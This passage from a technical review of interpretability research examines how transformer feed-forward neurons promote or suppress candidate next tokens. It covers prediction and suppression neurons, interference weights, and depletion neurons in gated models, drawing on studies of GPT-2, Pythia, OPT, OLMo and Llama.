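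However, selection can make the two kinds of token look different even when the scores are random. Suppose a leader and one rival have equal logits, and a layer adds a random score to each, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. When the rival wins, its score averages +0.56 and the old leader's averages −0.56. If the leader has 100 equally close rivals instead, the new leader's score averages +2.5, because it is the highest of many draws, while the old leader's averages only −0.03. This resembles the GPT-2 result (1.3 and 0.1), even though the random scores favour neither promotion nor elimination. With so many possible replacements, the one that takes the lead tends to have had an unusually large boost, and the old leader can be overtaken without an unusually low score.

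The way elimination events were chosen provides a good reply to this objection. Each event is the update at which a leading token fell furthest, and a token that drops far down the ranking usually has a low score itself. In the example with 100 rivals, if the draw is repeated 24 times, once for each GPT-2 layer, and only the draw in which the leader falls furthest is kept, the leader's score averages about −1.9. This selection should make fallen tokens look pushed down, yet their mean score in GPT-2 was +0.1. The layer-by-layer analysis is also less affected by selection, because it includes every leading token whether or not it kept its place. So the saturation rows show little that selection would not produce anyway, but the elimination rows support the 2022 conclusion if zero is a sensible reference point.

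The reply has limits, because how far a token falls also depends on how many tokens are close behind it. In an early layer, where many tokens have similar logits, a small disadvantage can drop the leading token thousands of places. Geva and colleagues don't report which layers their elimination events came from. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) found that early leaders are often placeholders in four models from GPT2-XL to Llama3-8B. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top-ranked tokens were among the ten most frequent in English Wikipedia, compared with 33% of the final predictions. Later layers replaced about 80% of these early guesses. Many elimination events may therefore be cases where a word like "the" is replaced once the model has processed some context. Overtaking is a natural explanation for such cases, but they are weak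 evidence about what happens when two plausible answers compete.

### The missing rivals and the position of zero

The 2022 table omits the rivals' scores, which would have helped a great deal. For each saturation event, it gives the score of the token that rose but not of the token it displaced, and for each elimination event, it gives the score of the token that fell but not of its successor. The scores are also not centred on the average token's score, which could change the conclusion. If the ten dominant sub-updates in GPT-2 gave the average token a mean score of +1, the centred means would be +0.3 for risen tokens and −0.9 for fallen ones, and the same data would favour elimination. If the average token's mean score were −1, the centred means would be +2.3 and +1.1.

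In GPT-2, zero is far from a neutral score. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) reports a typical logit of about −78 for the token that the 12-layer version predicts. A shift common to both kinds of event can't remove the gap of 1.2 between the means for risen and fallen tokens. This is the best defence of the uncentred table, but promotion and elimination would both produce such a gap.

Oskin comes closest to supplying the missing measurements. He centred the scores and compared winning and losing tokens directly in six models, three of which he trained himself. The components he studied are single feed-forward neurons and single channels of attention heads. For each model, he collected 100 pairs of text positions. The two positions in a pair share their last four tokens but lead to different confident predictions, X at one and Y at the other, so X is a serious candidate at the position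 where it loses.

He then added up every component's direct contribution to X at the position where Y wins. The total was still positive in at least 95% of pairs. X typically kept between 48% and 73% of the support that its main promoters gave it where it won, and Y beat it by a median of three to five logits. This fits the idea that Y overtook X. But a positive total only means that X scored above the average token, as any plausible candidate would. A late layer could still have pushed X down after earlier layers had raised it.

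Comparing X with another candidate from the model's top fifty is more informative. If some components specifically opposed X, then X should have a higher ratio of negative to positive contributions than the other candidate.

| Model | Negative ÷ positive contributions, losing token | Same, another candidate | Same, random token | Logit gain for the losing token without its 8 strongest opponents | Same, another candidate |
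|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 124M | 0.86 | 0.88 | 1.01 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 0.86 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.91 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

The losing token faced no more opposition than the winning one. Oskin looked for components that suppressed a token and whose removal would let that token win, and concluded that there were none. Removing eight of the winner's promoters changed the prediction in 30% to 72% of pairs, depending on the model, while removing the loser's eight strongest opponents let it win in only 8% to 26%. The losing token also received a lot of support. Its total was between 63% and 84% of the winner's in all six models, while a random token's was about zero.

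Such sums can easily mislead. One of the models Oskin trained was an exception, with a negative total for the losing token in 39% of pairs. Four attention channels were writing large, nearly constant amounts at every position, and when he subtracted those constants, the figure fell to 3%.

This is better evidence for promotion than the 2022 table, but it pools attention with feed-forward neurons and sums over all layers, so it can't show what the feed-forward layers do on their own. It also covers only confident predictions on ordinary text. And because it compares two candidates, it would miss any suppression that affects all candidates equally.

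### How few sub-updates decide a prediction

The ten dominant sub-updates come from 0.24% of a layer's neurons. Geva and colleagues found that they typically make up about 5% of the layer's total weight (the sum of |m_i| × ‖v_i‖ over all neurons), and more than 10% in some layers. The typical 5% is about 20 times their share of the neurons, but the table still leaves out about 95% of the weight in a typical layer.

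In GPT-2's saturation events, the dominant ten sub-updates have a mean score of 1.3, for a total of 13. Random sub-updates have a mean of only 0.01, but there are 4,086 neurons outside the top ten. At that mean, allowing for rounding, their scores would add up to between 20 and 61, so together they probably do more for the risen token than the dominant ten do. In elimination events, the dominant ten add up to about 1. The others could easily outweigh that even with a mean below 0.01, so the table doesn't show what the layer as a whole did to the fallen tokens.

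Most small contributions may cancel out, leaving a few to determine the result. Oskin's work supports this, but only if the few are chosen by their effect on the predicted token rather than by their size. In a GPT-2-sized model that he trained, he removed 16 components at a time and divided the drop in the predicted token's logit by the average change in all the other logits. The ratio was 5.1 when he removed the components that contributed most to the predicted token and 3.0 when he removed those with the largest activations. Large activations tend to disturb the whole distribution, so the ten largest sub-updates may not be the ones that matter most for a particular token.

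How concentrated a prediction looks also depends on whether contributions are measured against the net total or the sum of the positive ones. If two components add 5 and 4 to a token's logit, a thousand add 1 each and a thousand subtract 1 each, the net gain is 9, and the two largest components are enough to account for 90% of it. Accounting for 90% of the positive contributions would take about 900 components. Contributions also cancel heavily in real models. Across the 18 models that Oskin examined, the contributions against the predicted token were a median of seven times as large as the net total.

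| Model | Components that carry 90% of the net total | Components that carry 90% of the absolute total | Top components removed before a typical prediction changes | Smallest set found that gives the same prediction alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 124M | 81 | 21,390 | 16 | 6 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 162 | 122,212 | 16 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 191 | 210,394 | 32 | 2 |
| Mistral 7B | 330 | 194,783 | 64 | 2 |

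Heavy cancellation almost guarantees a small net count, so the removal results are more convincing than the count. Removing the same number of random components rarely changed the prediction.

The figures in the last column need more care. Oskin searched for a small set of components that still gave the model's original token when he set all the others at that position to zero. Random sets of the same size never did. But the search uses the known answer, and it succeeded for only 32 of 60 predictions in Qwen2.5 7B and 47 of 60 in Mistral 7B. Often several different sets worked. Zeroing the other components also removes support for rival tokens, so the test can't show whether the intact model needs to suppress those tokens.

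Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found similar concentration in feed-forward neurons alone. They studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, using prompts such as "The parents", after which "are" should score higher than "is". When they kept about 200 of the most important neurons and set the rest to their average activations, the model retained almost all of its preference for the correct verb. They measured this preference as the difference between the two verbs' logits, which does not show whether the neurons raised the correct verb's logit, lowered the other's, or both.

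So a few dozen to a few hundred components can account for a prediction, even though thousands contribute to it. The top-ten cutoff in the 2022 experiment was not unreasonably small, but ranking by size was a poor way to find the neurons that determine which candidate token is predicted. Attention also contributes. In Oskin's counts for eleven models trained by others, it supplied 22% to 40% of the components that carried 90% of the net total. Between 55% and 93% of those components were in the last quarter of the layers, partly because late components write more directly to the logits.

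### Does the result carry over to newer models?

WikiLM and GPT-2 date from 2018 and 2019, and no published study seems to have repeated the score table on a model from 2025 or 2026. The method would still work, because the scores in the 2022 table already include the coefficient, so a value vector reversed by a negative coefficient would count with the correct sign. Gated neurons often have negative coefficients, as did 47% of the components carrying a prediction in Qwen2.5 1.5B and 48% in Llama-3.2 1B, against 0% in the 12-layer GPT-2. The events also occur in newer models. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) defines a token's "settling layer" in essentially the same way as saturation, and applies it to models including Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20B.

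Predictions may settle in later layers in newer models. *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (2026) compares several generations of models and finds that newer ones have less redundancy between layers and are less suited to stopping early. It suggests that better training data and changes in architecture can shift computation towards later layers. If that is right, the 20% saving from WikiLM is a poor guide to current models. More predictions would also be settled in the late layers, and Geva and colleagues found strong scores against the leading token in the last layers of WikiLM and GPT-2.

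## Output weights: neurons that raise and neurons that lower sets of tokens

Unlike the scores in the 2022 study, value vectors don't depend on which texts the models were given or which moments the researchers selected. An analyst can therefore project all of a model's value vectors to the vocabulary, sort them by whether they raise or lower a particular set of tokens, and see in which layers each kind is common. Gurnee and colleagues did this for every neuron in five 24-layer GPT-2 models with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. They concluded that the 2022 account needed amending because late feed-forward layers suppress concepts as well as promote them.

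### Sorting value vectors by the shape of their scores

A GPT-2 model of this size has 98,304 value vectors, too many to read one by one, so Gurnee and colleagues summarised each with a few statistics. They computed the cosine between each value vector and every token's row of the unembedding matrix. A cosine is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, so it depends only on their directions. Each neuron has about 50,000 of these cosines, and the shape of their distribution shows roughly what the neuron does.

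The simplest statistic is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. For the other two, subtract the mean from each number and divide by the standard deviation. Call the result z. Then

skew = average of z³

kurtosis = average of z⁴

Cubing keeps the sign, so skew is positive when the most extreme tokens lie above the mean and negative when they lie below it. The fourth power removes the sign and magnifies outliers, so kurtosis is high when a few tokens lie far from the others in either direction. A bell curve has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3, though some papers subtract 3 from kurtosis to make the bell curve's value 0.

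For example, take a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens and four possible value vectors:

| What the value vector does | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 1 to ten tokens | 0.01 | +9.8 | 98 | Prediction neuron |
| Subtracts 1 from ten tokens | 0.01 | −9.8 | 98 | Suppression neuron |
| Adds 1 to half the tokens, subtracts 1 from the rest | 1 | 0 | 1 | Partition neuron |
| Adds 1 to five tokens, subtracts 1 from five others | 0.01 | 0 | 100 | None of these |

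Gurnee and colleagues found clear examples of all three labels. One prediction neuron raises the numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years. A suppression neuron lowers tokens that contain an opening parenthesis, and a partition neuron raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers those that don't. High kurtosis means that a neuron affects a few tokens much more than the rest, but those tokens may have nothing in common, so the researchers also ran automated tests for shared properties, such as containing a digit.

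Skew and kurtosis are both computed after subtracting the mean, so they largely avoid the arbitrary zero that makes raw scores hard to interpret. In a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, adding 1 to the scores of ten tokens has the same effect on the output probabilities as subtracting 1 from the other 990, and the test labels both as "prediction". It therefore treats the small group as the one that moved. This convention is sensible but, like centring, it ignores which tokens are plausible in a given text.

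### Prediction neurons, then suppression neurons

In all five GPT-2 models, prediction neurons become increasingly common from about the middle layer onwards, until the very end, where suppression neurons suddenly and greatly outnumber them. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for input and output tokens, which could have produced this pattern artificially, so Gurnee and colleagues repeated the survey on five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The results were largely the same.

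The survey is more consistent with the 2022 results than the two papers' conclusions might suggest. Geva and colleagues had already found large negative scores for the leading token in the last two layers of GPT-2, and suppression neurons are a plausible source of them. The amendment also applies only to late layers. It provides little information about the first half of the model, where few neurons of either kind appear and projecting a value vector directly to the vocabulary is least reliable.

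Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, extended the count to 11 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Phi families. The number of prediction neurons peaked about 85% of the way through the layers, and suppression neurons were densest in the final few. In the Phi models, nearly 15% of the neurons per layer were prediction neurons and 25% were suppression neurons, five to eight times the density in GPT-2. This implies that each type makes up only about 2% to 5% of the neurons per layer in GPT-2, so most neurons there have neither label.

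Lad and colleagues proposed that models work in four stages, with the last two corresponding to these neurons. In "prediction ensembling", many components together turn the features built up so far into plausible next tokens. In "residual sharpening", suppression neurons may delete features no longer needed, lower the probability of invalid tokens or adjust the model's confidence.

Suppression can flatten a distribution as well as sharpen it, so the name "sharpening" covers only some of its effects. If three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, lowering the logits of the second and third by 1 raises the first to 80%, which sharpens the distribution. Lowering only the first token's logit by 1 reduces its probability to 36% and flattens the distribution. Lad and colleagues saw signs of both effects. In some Pythia models, the entropy of the intermediate prediction rises in the final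 layers, which they interpreted as a correction of overconfidence.

The evidence for the stages is mostly that changes in neuron counts and changes in predictions occur at the same depth. As prediction neurons become common, the prediction read from the residual stream quickly approaches the final one. After about 90% of the layers, prediction neurons become rarer, but the prediction keeps approaching the final one, sometimes faster than before. Lad and colleagues suspect that suppression neurons take over, but attention, unlabelled neurons and entropy neurons also write to the stream in those layers. Removing late feed-forward outputs is a more direct test than counting neurons.

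### Why lower tokens that are likely to come next?

Gurnee and colleagues found that suppression neurons fire far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress than when it doesn't. This is surprising because one would expect a neuron that suppresses years to fire when a year would be wrong. The researchers' explanation is that these neurons fire when a year is plausible but not certain.

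Suppression can improve predictions in such cases. Suppose a neuron lowers the logits of all years by 1, and the model ends up giving years a total probability of 30%. Without the neuron, it would have given them 54%. The model's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, so:

- if the next token is a year, the neuron raises the loss by 0.58;
- if the next token is anything else, the neuron lowers the loss by 0.42.

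On average, the neuron helps as long as a year comes next less than 42% of the times it fires. If a year comes next 35% of the time, the neuron fires where years are unusually common, but it still improves the model because the model would otherwise overestimate the probability of a year.

This kind of suppression differs from eliminating a particular competitor. Lowering every year's score by the same amount makes years less likely relative to other tokens, but it can't help the model choose between 1970 and 1971. It can change the top-ranked token only by replacing a year with a token that isn't a year.

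Gurnee and colleagues also found many prediction and suppression neurons for the same class of tokens. They proposed that these neurons form an ensemble. Each gives a noisy estimate of whether, for example, the next token is a year, and their sum is more accurate than any single estimate. If the errors are independent, the average of ten estimates has about a third of the error of one. Having both kinds of neuron makes sense in GPT-2 because a neuron's coefficient can be large only when it is positive. A neuron that raises year tokens can't lower them much, so correcting an overestimate takes other neurons whose value vectors point the opposite way.

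If this is right, labelling each neuron separately can be misleading. Suppose six neurons each add 1 to the logits of year tokens and four each subtract 1. The layer contains four active suppression neurons, but overall it raises those logits by 2. The logits are the same whether we describe the four neurons as opposing the prediction or as making it more precise.

Lad and colleagues tested the ensemble idea on words ending in "-ing". They collected passages of 24 tokens, half followed by the token "ing", and trained simple classifiers on neuron activations in GPT-2 XL to tell the two groups apart. Classifiers using several neurons beat those using one. The best single neurons were suppression neurons, which did about as well as the model, and groups of prediction neurons sometimes did better than the model.

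The result does not show that the model combines the classifiers' inputs, because a classifier with more inputs usually does better whether or not the model combines them. The classifiers also had an easier task, since they chose between two options while the model had to choose from the whole vocabulary. The success of suppression neurons still supports the earlier finding that they respond to the tokens they suppress. It also shows that a neuron's activation can be good evidence for a token even when its output lowers that token's logit.

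### What the counts leave out

A survey of value vectors gives every neuron equal weight, however often it fires. If a layer has 100 prediction neurons that each fire at 10% of positions and 200 suppression neurons that each fire at 1%, then on average 10 prediction neurons and 2 suppression neurons are active at each position. Skew and kurtosis also don't depend on the length of the value vector, so a neuron with a tiny effect can get the same label as one with a huge effect.

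About 1% of the neurons in a 24-layer GPT-2 have close counterparts in all the retrained models, and in the later layers almost all of these are prediction, suppression or partition neurons. They typically fire less often than other neurons in the same layer but have longer weight vectors, so we can't judge how much they contribute from their number alone.

In newer models the labels have a more basic problem. Reversing a gated neuron's second set of input weights, u, along with its value vector, v, changes nothing (g stands for the gate weights):

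SiLU(x·g) × (x·(−u)) × (−v) = SiLU(x·g) × (x·u) × v

In a gated model, flipping the signs of both a neuron's value vector and its up-projection weights reverses the skew, so a prediction neuron becomes a suppression neuron while the model behaves exactly as before. Training normally starts from random weights that favour neither sign, so both versions are equally likely. A survey that used only the skew of the value vectors should therefore find about as many prediction neurons as suppression neurons in every layer of a gated model, whatever the neurons do. The label is meaningful only if we know which sign the neuron's coefficient usually has. The GPT-2, Pythia and Phi surveys avoid this problem because those models have ungated GELU neurons.

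Kurtosis doesn't change when the sign of v is flipped, so it still identifies neurons that single out a few tokens. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) tracked it through the training of OLMo-2-7B. The median kurtosis started close to that of a normal distribution, rose sharply early in training and ended highest in the middle and final layers. Other model families had similar patterns, which suggests that modern models also learn token-specific neurons, mostly in the later part of the network.

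Looped models, which run the same block of layers several times before making a prediction, help show why these neurons tend to appear late. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) counted prediction and suppression neurons in several looped models and found that they tend to be distributed much as they are in ordinary models. In models with separate final layers that run only once, most of these neurons are in those layers rather than in the repeated block. Their position therefore seems to depend on how close a layer is to the output, not on how much computation comes before it.

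One of the models, Ouro, has no closing layers, so its prediction and suppression neurons are in the repeated block, which the model was trained to run four times. The survey's counts are based on weights, which are the same in every pass, so it would not detect whether a neuron was active in the first pass and silent in the last. Most of Ouro's passes also end without a prediction. At the start of each later pass, the early layers move the stream away from the representation of likely tokens that the previous pass built. A value vector that lowers a token in the first pass may therefore have little effect on the final logits.

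### One value vector, several sets of tokens

A neuron has one skew and one kurtosis, but its value vector may affect several unrelated groups of tokens. In the table above, the last vector raises five tokens and lowers five others. It is as selective as the prediction and suppression neurons, but its skew is zero because the two groups cancel. If one group were slightly larger, the neuron's label would describe only that group.

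Avrahamy and colleagues developed a method called ROTATE to separate such groups:

1. Start from the neuron's weight vector and search for a nearby direction with the highest possible kurtosis over the vocabulary. A penalty keeps the direction close to the original vector.
2. Record this direction as a "vocabulary channel", and mask the tokens that stand out most in it.
3. Search again from the original vector, so that other tokens can emerge. Repeat this up to 50 times.

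The method needs only the model's weights. Avrahamy and colleagues first checked that high kurtosis is a reasonable target, using neurons that earlier researchers had linked to single concepts. The median concept neuron had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95% in OLMo-7B.

They then applied ROTATE to 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. To test whether the channels were separable, they removed one at a time from a value vector, inserted the remainder into a prompt that asks the model to repeat words, and counted the tokens it generated. Removing a channel made its top tokens 87% to 90% rarer, while removing a different channel from the same neuron made them 14% to 24% more common on average, with wide variation between cases.

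The test shows that a value vector can carry several distinct groups of tokens, but it does not show how the neuron uses them in ordinary text. The prompt is artificial, and removing a direction that favours certain tokens is bound to make those tokens rarer. The finding is still a problem for a survey that gives each neuron one label. A value vector's channels cannot be activated separately, so the neuron writes all of them whenever it fires. Avrahamy and colleagues use the sign of a channel's skew to tell promotion from suppression, and one value vector could contain channels of both kinds.

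Suppose a neuron raises the scores of colour words and lowers those of month names. In a description of a painting, its main effect is to promote colours, because months were unlikely anyway. When the next word in a letter is likely to be a month, its main effect is to suppress months. The value vector and the coefficient can be identical in both texts, so even the coefficient's sign isn't enough to classify the neuron as a promoter or a suppressor.

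### When a negative weight does nothing useful

Some negative scores may serve no purpose. GPT-2 has far more tokens than dimensions in its residual stream, so the tokens' unembedding vectors cannot all be at right angles to one another. A value vector that points towards one token therefore also adds to the logits of many others and subtracts from the logits of many more. Training removes these side effects only to the extent that they harm predictions. Researchers call the useless or harmful side effects that remain "interference".

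Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, measured interference in a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They replaced the feed-forward layer with a transcoder, an approximate copy with more units, each of which tends to respond to a single theme. They then wrote out the direct weights that connect the model's inputs, transcoder units and output tokens, 331 million in all, and asked two questions about each weight:

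- Effectiveness: how much does the weight change the model's predictions?
- Helpfulness: how much does the loss rise on average when the researchers remove the weight? A negative figure means that the weight is harmful.

The size of a weight turned out to be a poor guide to its effect or its usefulness. After "IN", the direct path from the input token to the output raises "utions" the most, though "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. That weight can only make predictions worse, but it does little damage because other parts of the model outweigh it. A unit that responds to the ends of French words has some of its largest weights on Arabic-script tokens, and these weights are ineffective or harmful. Other weights make sense, such as those of a unit for Chinese text, which are most negative on pieces of Latin-script words like "European" that rarely belong in a Chinese sentence.

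For a weight w from a unit to a token, the effectiveness is approximately

½ w² × average of s² p(1 − p)

where s is the unit's activation and p is the token's probability. If p is close to zero whenever the unit is active, even a very negative weight has almost no effect. Many of the low scores in a vocabulary projection are probably like this: they lower tokens that had no chance of coming next.

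Turner and colleagues found that removing the least effective 70% of all weights raised the loss by only 0.01. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 48% were helpful on average, 13% had no effect and the rest were harmful, although many of these effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The total benefit from the helpful weights was about 13 times the total damage from the harmful ones. So interference is common but mostly weak, and the most effective weights were nearly all helpful.

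Positive weights had about 70% of the total effectiveness and negative weights about 30%. This split is only weak evidence about feed-forward layers in larger models, because the totals include weights inside attention and a one-layer model can't show a shift from prediction to suppression across layers.

The formula also tends to underestimate suppression, because p is the probability with the weight in place. If a weight lowers a token's logit by 5 and its probability falls from 50% to 0.7%, the formula gives 0.08. The quantity it approximates, the KL divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are), is 0.65. For a weight that raises a token from 0.7% to 50%, the formula gives 3.1 and the KL divergence is 1.8. Removing weights in order of effectiveness worked much better than removing them in order of size for every group except the negative weights from transcoder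 units to tokens. The underestimate may explain this exception. If so, the true share of negative weights is probably higher than 30%.

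## Input and output weights together: neurons that write against what activates them

Value vectors show which tokens a neuron raises or lowers, but not what activates it. Researchers who compared neurons' input and output weights found many that write against the direction that activates them. Often these neurons remove the current token or an intermediate feature from the residual stream, which resembles eliminating a competitor but isn't, because neither was a serious candidate for the next token.

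### Token detectors that lower their own trigger

The first clear examples came from OPT, a family of models that Meta released in 2022. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied versions with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so a neuron is either active or completely silent. In the lower half of each model, the researchers searched for neurons that respond to particular tokens whatever the earlier text:

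1. Keep the neurons for which one to five tokens account for at least 95% of activations.
2. Of those tokens, keep the ones that activate the neuron at least 95% of the time they occur.
3. Keep the neuron if the remaining tokens still account for at least 95% of its activations.

The largest model had 5,351 such token detectors, about 0.2% of its feed-forward neurons. Most respond to variants of one word. For example, neuron 34220 in layer 5 fires on "weather" with or without a capital letter or a leading space. Its value vector scores "patterns" (0.11) and "conditions" (0.10) highest, and "proof" (0.07) is also near the top. These are natural continuations, consistent with the 2022 account of promotion, but "weather" itself is near the bottom of the ranking, at −0.07.

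Voita and colleagues read the bottom of each ranking as well as the top, and found that over 80% of token detectors have value vectors that point away from the tokens that trigger the detectors. Vectors with random directions would do so about half the time. Geva and colleagues had read only the top of each ranking, where this pattern isn't visible.

The signal for the current token can also weaken without any layer subtracting it. Suppose the stream starts as a vector of length 1 pointing towards "weather", and later layers add a vector of length 3 at right angles to it. The stream's length is then √10, or about 3.2, and normalisation divides by that length. The score for "weather" therefore falls by 68%, although no layer wrote against it. Voita and colleagues call this implicit loss of the current token, and argue that the token detectors show explicit removal as well.

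### Removing information and eliminating a rival

"Weather" is rarely likely to follow "weather". Suppose the model gives "forecast" a probability of 40%, "patterns" 30% and a second "weather" 0.01%. Lowering the logit of "weather" by 2 raises "patterns" only to 30.003%, while lowering the logit of "forecast" by 2 raises "patterns" to 46% and makes it the most likely next word.

This comparison slightly understates the effect of the token detectors, since they may be the only reason the probability of "weather" is so low. In a model such as GPT-2, which shares one matrix between input and output, the residual stream starts out pointing towards the current token, so that token begins with a high logit that the model has to lower. In that sense the current token is a competitor, though this is true at every position in every text.

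A token detector also can't help choose between the answers that a particular text makes plausible, because it was selected for firing nearly every time its token occurs, whatever came before. A detector for "very" lowers the score of another "very" whether or not the text makes a second one likely. To help choose an answer by eliminating a rival, a neuron has to respond to the context that makes the rival wrong.

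The toy model with "tea", "coffee" and "sand" shows that writing against one's own input and lowering a rival are separate properties. Give its stream a third number that the unembedding matrix ignores, and consider three possible neurons:

| Input weights | Value vector | Dot product of the two | Direct effect on logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (0, −1.5, 0) | 0 | Lowers "coffee", raises "sand" |
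| (0, 1, 0) | (0, −1, 0) | −1 | Lowers "coffee", raises "sand" |
| (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, −1) | −1 | None |

The neuron in the top row responds to the direction of "tea" and lowers "coffee", so it eliminates a competitor without opposing its own input. The bottom neuron removes exactly what activated it and changes no logit. Only the middle neuron both opposes its input and eliminates a competitor. The sign of the dot product therefore doesn't determine whether a neuron eliminates competitors.

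The dot product of a neuron's input weights k_i and output weights v_i shows a kind of feedback. When the neuron adds m_i v_i to the stream, the stream's dot product with k_i changes by m_i (k_i·v_i). If k_i·v_i is negative and the coefficient m_i is positive, the neuron leaves less of the activating direction for later layers. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that, in GPT-2 models, almost all of the most frequently active neurons have nearly opposite input and output weights. The cosines seldom went beyond about ±0.8. The researchers listed both facts among their unsolved mysteries.

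### Enrichment and depletion in gated models

Gated neurons have two sets of input weights, g (the gate weights) and u, so there are more combinations of input and output weights. Gerstner and Schütze sorted the neurons of 12 gated models, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen, by the cosines of g and u with the value vector v. They counted a cosine as nonzero if it was above 0.5 or below −0.5.

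| | v lies along the gate weights g, in either direction | v does not lie along g |
|---|---|---|
| cos(u, v) above 0.5 | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
| cos(u, v) below −0.5 | Depletion | Conditional depletion |
| cos(u, v) in between | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |

While its gate is open, an enrichment neuron adds more of the direction it responds to, and a depletion neuron removes some of that direction. In the conditional versions, the gate responds to something else, such as whether the text calls for a verb. A proportional change neuron writes along its gate direction by an amount that depends on u, as the "when" neuron in OLMo-7B does. An orthogonal output neuron writes in a direction that neither set of input weights responds to.

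In Llama-3.2-3B, 25% of neurons write along a direction they read, and in layers 7 to 11 the share reaches 50%. More than 80% of these neurons are conditional enrichment neurons, so the two kinds of depletion neurons together make up less than 5% of all neurons in the model. Depletion is more common near the output. In all 12 models, the median of cos(u, v) is positive in early layers and negative in the last few.

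GPT-2 has the opposite order. Its neurons with opposed weights are mostly in earlier layers, and OPT's token detectors are also in the lower half of the model. Gerstner and Schütze conclude that gated models have quite a different internal structure. The contrast is less sharp if we count what gated neurons do while their gates are closed.

Their case studies show why the weights alone are hard to interpret. Neuron 9634 in layer 31 of OLMo-7B is a depletion neuron whose value vector points away from "again". Its weights u point towards "again" and its gate weights point roughly the other way, which gives three situations:

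| State of the stream | Gate input x·g | x·u | Coefficient | Effect on "again" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence both for and against "again" | Positive | Positive | Positive | Lowers it |
| Points away from "again" | Positive | Negative | Negative | Raises it |
| Points weakly towards "again" | Slightly negative | Positive | Slightly negative | Raises it |

The bottom row describes contexts such as the one after "once", where "again" is a plausible next word. If x·g is −1 and x·u is 2, the coefficient is −0.27 × 2 = −0.54, which reverses the value vector. Here, a neuron classified as a depletion neuron by its weights reinforces a candidate already in the stream.

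The neuron in the middle row also promotes a token, in a way, because it removes a direction that means "not again". Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the stream sometimes points in that direction by accident, because a model has more concepts than dimensions, and that the neuron corrects the error. Another neuron, 10900 in layer 29, promotes "these" when "these" is absent and words like "nowadays" are likely, which makes sense when the next words could be "these days".

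Only the neuron in the top row of the table could be eliminating a rival token. It often has a positive coefficient on punctuation before "meanwhile" or "instead", and it may be suppressing the rather similar "again". Gerstner and Schütze offer this as a possible interpretation and didn't test it by removing the neuron. They also chose their examples from the last layers, among neurons whose value vectors single out a few tokens, so such cases may be rare among other neurons.

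### What neurons do while their gates are closed

A gate is closed when its input is zero or negative. The neuron then still writes a little, with its usual sign reversed, so an enrichment neuron subtracts some of the direction it would otherwise add.

This matters because gates are closed most of the time. Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, measured ten gated models with up to 8 billion parameters and found that between 62% and 83% of gates were closed at a typical token. Between 53% and 91% of neurons in the middle layers had u and v pointing in broadly the same direction, a looser criterion than the ±0.5 threshold. Each of these neurons subtracts only a little when its gate is closed, but together they subtract a lot. On average, the next feed-forward layer writes against a direction in the stream by 15% to 46% of that direction's size. The effect varies widely across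 directions, and the layer amplifies between a fifth and a third of them.

Patrawala and colleagues reported in 2025 that adjacent layers tend to write against each other, and suggested that one layer adds candidate features and the next removes the unsuitable ones. If so, the cancellation would be evidence that the model eliminates candidates. Dam and Gopalakrishnan tested this by removing the previous layer's output from the next feed-forward layer's input, measuring how the next layer's response changed, and comparing the result with its response to other directions. The next layer wrote against the previous layer's output for a different token at least as strongly as against the output it had actually received. After they subtracted what all tokens share, the opposition to the previous layer's output was within 9% of the opposition to a random direction in nine of the ten models.

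So most of the cancellation doesn't depend on what the previous layer wrote, and rejection of particular candidates explains it poorly. To check the cause, Dam and Gopalakrishnan trained Qwen2.5-0.5B further while gradually reducing the negative part of the activation function to zero. The average cosine between adjacent layers' outputs rose from −0.18 to +0.02, but stayed at −0.17 in a control model with the same extra training. The altered model's loss was 0.165 nats higher (nats are the unit of loss with natural logarithms). The tests compare whole directions, so a layer could still single out a few features.

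Depletion neurons may also have more influence than you would expect from their number. According to Dam and Gopalakrishnan's summary, Gerstner and colleagues found in a 2026 follow-up, *Weakening Neurons*, that neurons with opposed u and v have a strong effect when their gate values are negative. The "again" neuron promotes "again" under the same condition.

### The pairing coordinate

To classify a neuron by what it usually does, one needs to know which direction activates it on real text. Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, measure this with the gradient of the neuron's coefficient, which is the direction in which a small change to the stream would raise the coefficient fastest. They average it over a sample of text positions to get a vector r_i, and then compute

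pairing coordinate of neuron i = r_i·v_i

If the coordinate is −0.2, adding a small multiple ε of the value vector to the stream lowers the neuron's own coefficient by about 0.2ε. Oh and colleagues call a neuron opposed if its coordinate is negative and amplifying otherwise. For a gated neuron, leaving out normalisation, the gradient is

SiLU(x·g) u + (x·u) SiLU′(x·g) g

where SiLU′ is the slope of SiLU. When the gate is closed, SiLU(x·g) is negative and u counts with its sign reversed. The coordinate therefore includes the closed-gate effect, which a cosine between weights misses.

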